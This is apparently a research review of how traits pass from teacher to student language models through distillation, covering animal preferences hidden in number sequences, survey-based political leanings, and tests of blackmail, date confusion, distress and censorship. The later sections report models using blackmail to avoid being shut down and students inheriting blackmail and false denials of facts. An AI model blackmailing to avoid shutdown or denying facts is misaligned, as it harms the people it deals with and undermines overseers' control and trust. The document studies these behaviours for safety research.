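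### Which part of "the same base" matters

Two base models can differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference made transfer fail between GPT and Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the differences separately. They used families of small models that had been trained in many versions, mainly Pythia-160M (160 million parameters). Some versions share their initialization, the random weights a model starts training from, but saw the training text in a different order. Others share the order but not the initialization, and others share neither. For OLMo models, they varied the training text itself instead of its order.

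"Initialization" has a narrower meaning here than in the theorem, which requires identical weights when distillation starts. Two Pythia models with the same random starting weights have very different weights by then, so the theorem applies only to the rows labeled "same model" in the table below.

The researchers tuned the teachers on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal, and trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. The trait score is the average probability the model assigns to the animal's name at the end of 50 new sentences of this kind. The researchers tried about ten teachers and 30 to 56 training recipes for each pairing of base models, with a control student for each recipe. The table shows how many students scored higher than every control student for the same pairing and animal. Gains are in percentage points over the control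 with the same recipe.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Runs | Beat every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same order | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
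| OLMo, same model | 1,050 | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different corpus | 2,100 | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 1,050 | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 2,100 | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 9,600 | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 5,520 | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transmission occurs in every row. Even when both initialization and order differ, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas by chance the count would exceed 586 only one time in twenty. Number sequences can therefore pass on a preference without a shared base, though sharing one makes a very large difference to how much passes.

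The medians include only runs that beat all the controls. This excludes 3% of runs for the same model, but 81% when initialization and order both differ. In the second case, only about nine runs in a hundred beat every control and gained 0.8 points or more. The true contrast is therefore even larger than the medians of 35.3 and 0.8 points suggest.

The selection can even reverse a comparison. For the dog preference alone, the average gain over all runs does not differ detectably between models that share only data order and models that share nothing. But the median gain among the selected runs is 3.3 points for the first group and 5.6 for the second, which makes sharing data order look harmful. The first median includes 28% of runs, and the second only 14%.

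Averages over all runs better show how a shared base model affects the resemblance. In Pythia, students with the teacher's exact base gained 45 points more for dogs than students that shared neither initialization nor order. Sharing only the initialization added about 7 points, and sharing only the order added nothing measurable. Most of the advantage therefore comes from sharing both, which means starting distillation with the same weights. In OLMo, the same-model advantage was 8 to 9 points, and sharing only the initialization had no detectable benefit.

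Confounding can't account for much of this. Before tuning, the 160M Pythia models gave the animals used in the experiment probabilities between 0.11% and 1.24%, so their starting scores could differ by only about a point, far less than 45. The gains are also already relative to controls. Confounding would be a much more serious concern for harm avoidance, where the student models began up to 21 points apart.

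The effect of sharing a base model also depends on when training stops. In Pythia, same-model transmission typically peaked after 3 to 10 passes over the data and then declined, while average transmission between different models was still rising after 20. Long training also damaged the Pythia students' general ability to predict text, so the largest gains between different models may not occur in ordinary distillation.

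### Teachers from another family

Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference and found no transmission across model families. The teacher had learned to count letters, and the students were trained on its ordinary answers, which had nothing to do with counting. A Qwen student improved by 16.8 points at counting letters, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family reached 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control.

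With different families, the control student has an additional job. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data*, numbers from an unmodified Qwen teacher already caused substantial shifts in which animals and plants students of other families favored. Such a student is learning to write like Qwen, and some of its preferences change along the way. Its score can be written as

student = h + c + bt + e

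where h is the score of the student's own base and c is the shift caused by training on this particular foreign model's output. Someone who compared the student only with its untrained base would count c as inheritance of the teacher's favorite animal.

The control must therefore match both models in the pair. A Gemma student of a Qwen teacher needs a Gemma control trained on unmodified Qwen data, because a control trained on Gemma data would leave c in the result. If several teachers share one base and their students share another, c shifts the intercept but does not change the slope. The transmission term of the Price equation includes c in any case.

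Preferences transfer between model families more easily through prose than through numbers, as harm avoidance did through Tang and Yen's science answers. Readable traces of the preference may explain some of this. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of ordinary answers written by a teacher that favored Catholicism, from which earlier researchers had removed every reference to it they could detect. About one answer in two hundred still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When a stricter judge filtered a new version of the data, students named Catholicism about half as often. Any model could learn from such words, so their effect would not depend much on a shared base model.

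### When the teacher scores instead of writing

When Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation, they no longer found a consistent advantage for students that shared their teacher's base. They tested bear and lion preferences on all 100 ordered pairings of ten Pythia-160M models, and every student ended up with a stronger preference than its control.

The probable reason is that the teacher's preference shows in its next-token probabilities even when the animal does not appear in the text. The bear-loving teacher ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as its unmodified version did. In a version of the experiment that used only the ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from the comparison greatly reduced transmission between copies of the same model and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. A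 word like "bear" means much the same in both Pythia models, unlike a slight excess of certain numbers.

An experimenter could therefore avoid the modifier by using token probabilities, but the resulting slope would provide little information about students trained on text.

### Good teachers can be poor students

Tang and colleagues found that b, which describes a pair of models, depends on the teacher's ability to pass on a preference and the student's ability to pick it up, and that these abilities develop at different times. They took checkpoints of Pythia-160M from 13 stages of its original training and used each one as a teacher for every other. Numbers from a teacher built on the step-85,000 checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself, which picked up preferences only weakly from any teacher.

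A simple product describes these results well:

transmission from i to j ≈ sᵢ × rⱼ

where sᵢ is how well model i passes on the preference and rⱼ is how well model j picks it up. With a correction for how close together the two checkpoints are, this accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in thirteen such grids, and for 90% to 97% when the researchers predicted results they had held back.

The formula explains why swapping teacher and student can change the outcome. Suppose hypothetical model A has s = 0.8 and r = 0.2, and model B has s = 0.5 and r = 0.6. Ignoring any bonus for a shared base, A passes 0.48 to B, while B passes only 0.10 to A. Testing A on a copy of itself would give 0.16, which might lead an experimenter to wrongly conclude that A's output is fairly safe to train on.

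Something close to this happened with real models when the researchers retrained Pythia-160M with nominally the same settings. The retrained version passed the dog preference strongly to the original model but picked up little from the original. With long enough training, the original learned more from the retrained version's numbers than a copy of that version did. Such reversals were rare. In 70 of 72 comparisons that held the Pythia teachers' numbers fixed, the student with the teacher's own base stayed ahead throughout.

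How well a model teaches or learns can vary. The original Pythia-160M learned well from its retrained version's numbers, but in on-policy distillation it learned little from any larger Pythia model. Yet it passed the bear preference to all of those with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The best teachers and students also changed with the animal.

The slope of a regression therefore depends on which models are the teachers and which are the students. A study in which large models always teach small ones, as in commercial distillation, measures only one direction. To separate the two abilities, an experimenter has to use each base model as both teacher and student. Tang and Yen trained several students on each teacher, and this design would add the reverse pairings.

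### Equal scores, unequal students

Even with the same base models in the same roles, two teachers with equal trait scores may pass on different amounts of the trait. Tang and colleagues gave Pythia-160M teachers a preference for bears by training them on about 8,000 invented documents on unrelated topics, each of which mentioned in passing that people love bears. The teachers preferred bears about equally whether the mention came near the beginning or the end of their documents. But among students trained on-policy, those whose teachers were trained with the mention near the beginning acquired far less of the preference than those whose teachers were trained with it near the end.

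The wording of the documents affected teachers and students in opposite ways. First-person documents ("I've always found bears deeply endearing") produced the most bear-loving teachers and the least bear-loving students. Third-person documents did the reverse, and a mixture fell in between. A line through the three group averages, plotting students' preference against teachers', would therefore slope downward. These results come from one animal and one small model, with five teachers and about ten students for each set of documents, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other cases.

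Among teachers tuned the same way, a stronger preference did predict more transmission through numbers. A regression should therefore control for how a teacher acquired its trait as well as for its base model, either by holding each constant or by comparing only teachers that share it.

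## Stated values: political, educational and religious opinions

Unlike a favorite animal, a political leaning has to be measured across many questions, because a model may side with Democrats on one and Republicans on the next. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured such leanings with US survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They trained teachers to answer like one group of Americans or another, then trained students on those teachers' answers to questions on other topics. The students followed their teachers only slightly.

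The study compares Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. A question qualified if the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the answer scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The groups can still be close on such a question, for example if one splits 52–48 on a yes-or-no question and the other splits 48–52. The teachers trained on paraphrases of half the questions in each set (the covered questions). The other half (the uncovered questions) tested whether a leaning extended to questions the teachers had not trained on.

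### The agreement score

The trait score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives the second group's. For party, the first group is Democrats. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and matches Democrats on 54, Republicans on 36 and neither on 10. Its score is 54/90, or 0.60.

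An answer can match neither group because many questions have more than two options. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, one group's majority answer is "very harmful", the other's is "somewhat helpful", and the model answers "somewhat harmful". That answer is closer to the first group's, but the score excludes it. The score can therefore change without any new agreement. If the model above switched 18 of its Republican answers to answers that match neither group, its score would rise to 54/72, or 0.75.

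Among models trained on the opinions, unmatched answers were usually less than 3% of answers to covered questions, but 8% to 19% of answers to uncovered ones. Liu and colleagues also tried dividing by the total number of questions, and their conclusions about these models stayed the same. They did not repeat this check for the student models, which may give more unmatched answers because the students were never trained on the survey.

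Excluding some answers can change the results a great deal. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the study let the model answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and then excluded those answers.

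The agreement score also can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes the relation between students' and teachers' scores curved. Suppose that students inherit a tenth of their teacher's log-odds, the scale that made this relation linear for Qwen refusals. Teachers scoring 0.40 and 0.60 then have students scoring 0.49 and 0.51, a slope of 0.10. Teachers scoring 0.90 and 0.97 have students scoring 0.555 and 0.586, a slope of 0.45. The rule of inheritance is the same, but the second slope is steeper because teachers near a limit have little room to differ. If the students are near a limit instead, the slope is too flat. Using log-odds would solve this for most teachers, but log-odds are infinite for a score of exactly 0 or 1, and Liu and colleagues' most Republican model scored 0.00.

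### From the training data to the teacher

All the teachers in the distillation experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues varied the share of training examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They first trained every teacher to imitate these answers, then trained some further with DPO, some with GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when an answer it generates matches the target), and some with both.

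Most teachers' scores were more extreme than the mixture they were trained on. After imitation alone, a teacher trained on 60% Democratic answers scored 0.72, and one trained on 40% scored 0.26. A 20-point difference in the data became a 46-point difference in the teachers' scores.

Part of the exaggeration comes from the scoring, which records only the model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 1. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank, especially after imitation alone, but did not disappear. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the mixture in their data.

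The amount of exaggeration depends on the training. Teachers trained with DPO and then GRPO needed 80% Democratic data to reach 0.74 and 30% Democratic data to reach 0.22, so a 50-point difference in the data became a 52-point difference in the teachers.

All of this happens before distillation, so it doesn't belong in the slope or the transmission term. It would distort the slope if an experimenter plotted students against their teachers' training data instead of their teachers' scores. Suppose the two students in each of these party comparisons ended up 4 points apart. The slope against the training data would be 0.20 for the imitation teachers and 0.08 for the others, while the slope against the teachers' scores would be 0.09 and 0.08, respectively.

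### From the teacher to the student

For each attribute and each type of training, Liu and colleagues chose one teacher that leaned toward the first group and one that leaned toward the second. Across the five types of training, the two teachers differed by an average of 49 points on party, 65 on religion and 75 on education. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. For WinoGrande, the teacher chose which of two nouns fit a blank and answered with a single digit. For MMLU, the exam used in the sycophancy experiment, it answered with a single letter. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it wrote a worked solution.

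The preference gap is the agreement score of the student whose teacher leaned toward the first group, minus that of the student whose teacher leaned toward the second. As with harm avoidance, the share passed on is this gap divided by the gap between the teachers. The table gives average gaps in points, with newly calculated shares in brackets.

| Model | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
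|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 (0.09) | 3.8 (0.13) |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 (0.06) | 3.8 (0.13) |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.03) |

These shares are far below the 0.62 and 0.74 for harm avoidance that Qwen teachers passed on through their science answers. One possible reason is that a digit or a letter can convey much less of a teacher's character than a page of explanation. However, GSM8K solutions are longer, and the traits and models also differ. On the 100 covered party questions, a gap of 3.6 points amounts to fewer than four answers.

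The Qwen gaps may just be noise. When Liu and colleagues retrained their opinion models with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, depending on the model and the training. If students' scores vary by about 4 points, a single gap has a standard error of 5.7 points, and averaging over a student model's 45 pairs of students reduces it to about 0.8. Gaps of 3.6 points or more are then clearly distinguishable from zero, but the Qwen gaps of 1.5 and 1.0 are not.

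The teachers differed twice as much on questions covered in their training as on other questions, but the students differed by about the same amount on both. Much of what the teachers learned about particular questions evidently did not pass to the students, though something more general did. The slope for Llama students is therefore 0.06 when the test includes questions from the teachers' training and 0.13 when it does not.

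Liu and colleagues show the gaps by attribute, benchmark and type of teacher training in a graph without printed values. All the average gaps are positive. The gap between students was largest for religion, even though the teachers differed more on education, so religious leanings passed on at a higher rate than educational ones. The teachers' training mattered most, and as with the bear-loving teachers, teachers with similar scores passed on their leanings to different degrees. Teachers trained by imitation and then DPO were the furthest apart on average, at 65 points, but their students had the smallest gap. Teachers trained by imitation and then GRPO were 63 points apart, and their students had the largest gap.

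No student shared its teacher's base model. Llama-3.2-3B comes from the same family as the teachers, but it followed them no more closely than OLMo-2-1B did. There are only three students, and they also differ in size, so this comparison can't show how much model family matters.

The study reports only the gaps between students, not their individual scores, and it has no control students. It therefore provides a slope but no intercept, and the transmission term remains unknown.

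### Opinions or option numbers?

Survey answers and WinoGrande answers are both option numbers, so a student might inherit a preference for "1" or "2" instead of an opinion. Individual teachers answered "1" on anywhere from 13% to 95% of WinoGrande questions, though "1" was correct 51% of the time. The two religion teachers trained by imitation and then GRPO differed by 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". The teachers were right only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, so students mostly learned from their answers which number to prefer.

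A habit of favoring certain answer numbers can look like a religious leaning. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelical majority answer has a higher number than the other group's. A model with no opinions would therefore score 0.67 if it always chose the higher-numbered of the two answers, and 0.33 if it always chose the lower. In all five types of training, the evangelical-leaning teacher did choose "1" less often than its counterpart. Reversing the order of the survey options also reversed most of the opinion models' apparent leanings, which suggests that the models had learned answer numbers at least as much as content.

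Liu and colleagues argue that option numbers can't fully explain the gaps, because gaps also appeared when students were trained on MMLU's letter answers, which the teachers chose about equally often, and on GSM8K's worked solutions. This is good evidence that students inherit something even without a number habit in the training data. But they still answered the survey with numbers, so it doesn't show that they inherited an opinion.

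A different habit, choosing the first option regardless of its content, could have hidden some of the inheritance. Before any opinion training, Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen and OLMo base models did this for at least 95% of the questions. If the smaller students kept much of this habit, their answers could rarely show any leaning, and the shares in the table are too low.

### Values that come with the base model

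Liu and colleagues' teachers all shared one base model, but a sample of released models would include several. This matters because base models seem to have values of their own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score replies during preference training. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further. In earlier work, Christian's team had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

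The new study found the same pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The underlying language models differed in the same way, even before instruction training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, with identical settings. The difference between the two models narrowed early in training, then leveled off about a third of the way through without disappearing. In further runs, the two converged only after roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model based on Qwen, which favored relationships even more than Gemma's did, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

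So if two models share a base and profess the same values, both may have got those values from the base rather than one learning them from the other. Their resemblance would inflate a slope pooled across bases, as in the invented example for animal preferences. Because these differences persist, Llama and Gemma students of the same teacher would probably often keep different values, and so have different intercepts.

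Models can resemble each other closely even without a shared base. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from ten US and Chinese developers 3,000 everyday dilemmas drawn from Reddit. Each option represented one of ten values, such as security, benevolence or power. How often the models chose each value correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. A student that matched its teacher this well would be no more similar to it than these models are to each other.

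### Stated values and acted-on values

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, contrasting the principles a model gives in answer to general questions with its decisions in concrete situations. Liu and colleagues' survey measures stated values. Christian and colleagues' word rankings do too, more loosely, although a reward model's scores shape the behavior of the models trained on them. The harm avoidance test was closer to measuring revealed preferences because models had to give up something to avoid harm, although the scenarios were imaginary.

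In Huang and colleagues' study, models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated only weakly with their choices in the dilemmas, at 0.32 on average. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. Asking models to reason first does not seem to fix the mismatch. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' dialogue often departed from their stated values even when they had reasoned explicitly about them.

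Models are also poor at predicting their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behavior. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions, but they did just as well, at 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Models also predicted that they would behave harmfully less often than AI agents in general. So if a student's self-description matches its teacher's, both may be repeating a common and rather flattering view of AI assistants.

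We therefore can't infer a slope for conduct from a slope for stated opinions, since either could be steep while the other is flat. Liu and colleagues have some evidence on how opinion training affects decisions, but only for models trained directly on opinions, not for the students. The mixture of opinions hardly changed those models' scores on two benchmarks of social stereotypes. It had more effect on DiscrimEval, in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, particularly when one party's answers dominated the training data. But the direction of the effect varied with the attribute and with which group dominated. Giving DiscrimEval to both teachers and students would provide a slope for decisions from the same distillation pairs.

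## Blackmail, date confusion, distress and censorship: changing only the teacher

In 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind measured the behavior, rather than the stated opinions, of students that shared a base model and training prompts but learned from different teachers. The teachers were ordinary released models, so their differences came from their developers' training, whereas most of the differences between teachers in the harm avoidance experiment came from deliberate tuning.

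An earlier experiment gave the team a practical reason to look at training answers. Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining (the initial training on general text) and trained them to imitate example answers. These models scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests, although they had skipped the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. If Gemini gets most of its safety-related habits from imitating example answers, it matters a great deal who writes those answers. The team does not claim that the same is true of other model families.

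### Three traits and their tests

The blackmail test modifies an Anthropic scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that the company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. When Anthropic ran scenarios of this kind in 2025, models from across the industry sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The trait score is the percentage of runs that a grading model classifies as blackmail.

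Date confusion means doubting that the year is 2026. In the test, a model responds to 800 prompts to summarize documents dated 2026. The score is the percentage of replies that express this doubt, in either the answer or the reasoning before it.

The distress test comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026). A user gives the model a task, often an impossible number puzzle, and rejects every answer. A grading model then rates each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, despair or self-criticism, and the trait score is the average rating. Soligo and colleagues found that in eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B was rated 5 or higher over 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

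A Gemini 3 Flash model trained only on Gemini's own example answers has all three traits. Olmo 3, the open model from the sycophancy experiment, has none of them after the same stage of training.

### Holding the student and the prompts fixed

Gemini and Olmo differ in base model, training prompts and training answers, any of which might explain why one blackmails and the other doesn't. To separate these factors, the DeepMind team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's training data and collected four sets of answers. One was the original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

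Since every student has the same base model and the same prompts, these can shift the intercept but not the slope.

The teachers differ in more than the trait, though, as the unmodified Qwen and Mistral teachers did in the harm avoidance experiment. There are also only three usable distillation pairs. The student trained on the original Olmo answers had two teachers, and the team tested neither of them directly, so the student can't be placed on the horizontal axis.

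### Three traits, three lines

On blackmail and date confusion, the students' scores rose and fell with their teachers'. The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro kept both traits, while the student trained on the original Olmo answers did not. But the students consistently scored below their teachers on date confusion and above them on blackmail. The choice of teacher made little difference on distress.

The invented numbers below show what these patterns could look like as regression lines, using three teachers that have one student each. The transmission term is the students' average minus the teachers' average.

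| Trait | Teachers | Students | Slope | Intercept | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date confusion (%) | 10, 40, 70 | 6, 24, 42 | 0.6 | 0 | −16 |
| Blackmail (%) | 10, 40, 70 | 36, 54, 72 | 0.6 | 30 | +14 |
| Distress (0–10) | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The slopes for blackmail and date confusion are identical, since replacing the 70% teacher with the 40% one lowers the student's score by 18 points in both cases. Only the intercepts differ, so students that exceed their teachers have not inherited the trait more strongly here than students that fall short. With intercept a and a slope b below 1, a student exceeds its teacher whenever the teacher scores less than a/(1 − b). For the invented blackmail line, that threshold is 75%, and a teacher at 90% would have a student at 84%.

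The real blackmail results may not fit such a line. In the invented example, no student can score below 30%, however low its teacher scores. Yet the real student trained on the original Olmo answers hardly blackmailed, though it shared its base model and prompts with the others. Something about those answers prevented the behavior, and a constant intercept can't represent that. Also, with three pairs, students would match their teachers' order by luck one time in six on each trait.

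For distress, the base model and the prompts seem to matter more than the teacher. Scores fell when the team replaced Gemini's own training prompts with Olmo's. When Gemini and Olmo were trained on the same Olmo data, Gemini still expressed more distress. This is a little surprising because Soligo and colleagues found that the base models of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts of distress when they continued the same half-written replies, and diverged only in later training. Both results could be right, because Gemini 3 Flash is a different model from Gemma, and a difference between base models may show only after both have been trained to chat.

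### Mixing two teachers' answers

The team also trained students on random mixtures of Gemini's answers and the original Olmo answers. If every answer has the same influence, a student's score should rise linearly with the share of Gemini answers. Date confusion rose smoothly with that share. Blackmail was noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce it. A weighted average of teachers, like the one used for Olmo's pool of 23 models, may therefore work for date confusion but underestimate how much blackmail a student picks up from a teacher that supplied little of its training text.

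Even for date confusion, some answers influence the student more than others. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. When the team used Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest, the student became confused about dates. When the team swapped the two sources, the student did not, even though more than 90% of the answers then came from Gemini. A random mixture with 30% Gemini answers also contains about 30% of Gemini's answers to those 734 prompts, so the smooth rise could come mostly from them. However, deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect.

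For blackmail, the equivalent group was 540 prompts where one of the answers involved role-play. But almost any set of Gemini answers affected blackmail to some extent. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, each refused by one of the models, was enough to raise blackmail.

The dose of a teacher's text therefore has at least two parts, the number of answers the student sees and the number of those that bear on the trait. The teacher's other traits may also matter. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data* found that when a teacher had several induced traits, they competed instead of passing on independently, and that more data could bring out the weaker ones.

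### A replication with open models

In July 2026 an independent researcher repeated parts of the experiment with models that anyone can download. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used to train Olmo, and each student came from a different model family than its teacher.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B. It blackmailed in nearly every run of a version of the scenario where its instructions conflicted with the company's plans. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (5%) before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 (26%) afterwards. The 450 runs came from three training seeds, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%.

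The fourth trait was censorship of Chinese politics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides 90 test questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, with more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. The trait score in the replication is the percentage of these facts that a model denies. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44%. Its base model was already considerably censored, so the researcher used Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The student denied about 1% of the facts before training and about 35% after, although a classifier had flagged only four of the 20,000 training answers as related to sensitive Chinese subjects, and the researcher had removed those four.

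The simplest summary of these results is the share of the distance to the teacher that the student covered:

share = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

| Trait | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (Gemma to Nemotron) | 100 | 4.7 | 25.8 | 0.22 |
| False denials (Qwen to Llama) | 44 | 1 | 35 | 0.79 |

The baseline in both rows is the untrained student, not a control student. The share equals a slope only if a teacher that scored the same as the untrained student would have left the student's score unchanged. DeepMind's blackmail results give reason to doubt this, because students there scored higher than their teachers. The censorship baseline is also doubtful, since Llama-3.2-3B had not been trained to chat and may have denied few facts because it gave few proper answers of any kind. If an honest teacher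 that denied 5% of the facts had produced a student that denied 10%, the slope between the two pairs would be (35 − 10)/(44 − 5), or 0.64.

The two shares also don't show that censorship is more heritable than blackmail, because the students differ in size and training, the teachers belong to different families, and the models reasoned before acting in the blackmail test but not in the censorship test. The censorship questions also make a high score for the teacher more likely, because Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those that an earlier Qwen model had answered least accurately.

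Another experiment was closer to a proper control. The researcher added 660 questions about China to the training data and had either Qwen or the more honest Gemma 3 27B answer them. The student denied about 48% of the facts when Qwen answered and 5% when Gemma did. Both students had the same base model, the same prompts and the same 20,000 other answers from Qwen, so the 43-point gap must come from who answered the last 3% of the prompts. Weighting teachers by their share of the text does not predict this result, since the average denial rate of the second student's teachers would be about 43% even if Gemma never denied anything.

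Distress also passed from teacher to student in the replication, unlike in DeepMind's experiment. A Qwen student of Gemma 3 27B expressed more distress than a similar student of Llama 3.1 70B, and longer replies do not seem to explain the difference. The Gemma student's outbursts were milder than its teacher's, and most of the increase came from replies rated 1 or 2. The choice of teachers may explain why the two studies disagree. Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case of distress, and DeepMind's three teachers may have been too alike in distress for their students to differ.

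Nobody has yet replicated the date confusion result. To find a suitable teacher, the researcher showed 64 documents dated 2026 to each of 11 Google models, and none of the 704 replies expressed doubt about the year. Gemini 3 Flash was among the 11, so the most likely explanation is that this shorter test was too weak to detect the trait.

### When censorship did not pass on

A student can also behave differently from its teacher. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of its own R1 model. They left it out because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. The difference may arise because Llama itself is uncensored.

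The company CTGT trained a student on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, mainly for financial calculations. According to Semafor, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in them. CTGT compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it, and concluded that the censorship had not carried over to the student. The company sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it tested only one teacher and one student.

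These results are compatible with a share of 0.79 elsewhere. Option pricing probably gives a teacher fewer chances to show its political habits than general conversation does, and a student that already has firm habits may change less than the small, untuned Llama. But the results mean that 0.79 is not the heritability of censorship in general.

### Students that cannot show the trait

The blackmail experiment failed with two other students. A Qwen3.5-9B base model trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in at most one run in 30. In a regression, both would count as students that inherited nothing.

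This would be misleading for Llama. Blackmail requires a model to read a series of emails, notice that one of them gives it leverage, form a plan and send a message. In one version of the test, Llama wrote up to 80 emails while posing as every character in the story. In another, which allowed only one email, 28 of its 60 replies degenerated into gibberish. Yet Llama took up most of Qwen's censorship, a trait that requires only a false sentence.

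DeepMind ran into the same problem with Olmo, and dealt with it by recording whether a model's reasoning showed that it had noticed the chance to blackmail. The score can then be split in two:

blackmail rate = recognition rate × blackmail rate when recognized

A student that notices the opportunity in 90% of runs and takes it in 10% of those scores 9%, the same as a student that notices it in 9% of runs and takes it every time. The two students have very different dispositions, and the second will probably become more dangerous if further training makes it more capable.

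Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its low score is weak evidence of restraint. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, but it also had the lowest rate of blackmail when it did notice. Training on those answers had therefore changed how inclined it was to blackmail, as well as how often it noticed the opportunity.

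The Qwen student is harder to classify. The researcher suspected that it lacked skill with tools, but the Nemotron student also used tools inconsistently, and both engaged with the scenario. In one transcript, the Qwen student marked the emails about the affair as personal and ignored them. In another, the Nemotron student considered using the affair as leverage and decided against it. The Qwen student may not have seen the opportunity for blackmail, or it may not have inherited any inclination to take it.

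Splitting the score could hide part of what a student inherits. The student may learn from its teacher to notice leverage, and an experimenter who looked only at runs where the student noticed it would miss that effect. A simple precaution is to instruct or train each candidate student to blackmail before the experiment. Any student whose score still stays near zero should not be in the regression.

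### What passes from teacher to student

DeepMind designed the experiment to distinguish between several explanations. One was that pretraining had fixed the traits, so Gemini would blackmail no matter which model's answers it was trained on. The results from the student trained on Olmo's answers rule this out for blackmail and date confusion. Another was subliminal learning, which DeepMind considers unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different random weights. That argument is good but not conclusive, since the animal experiments found weaker transmission between models with different starting weights.

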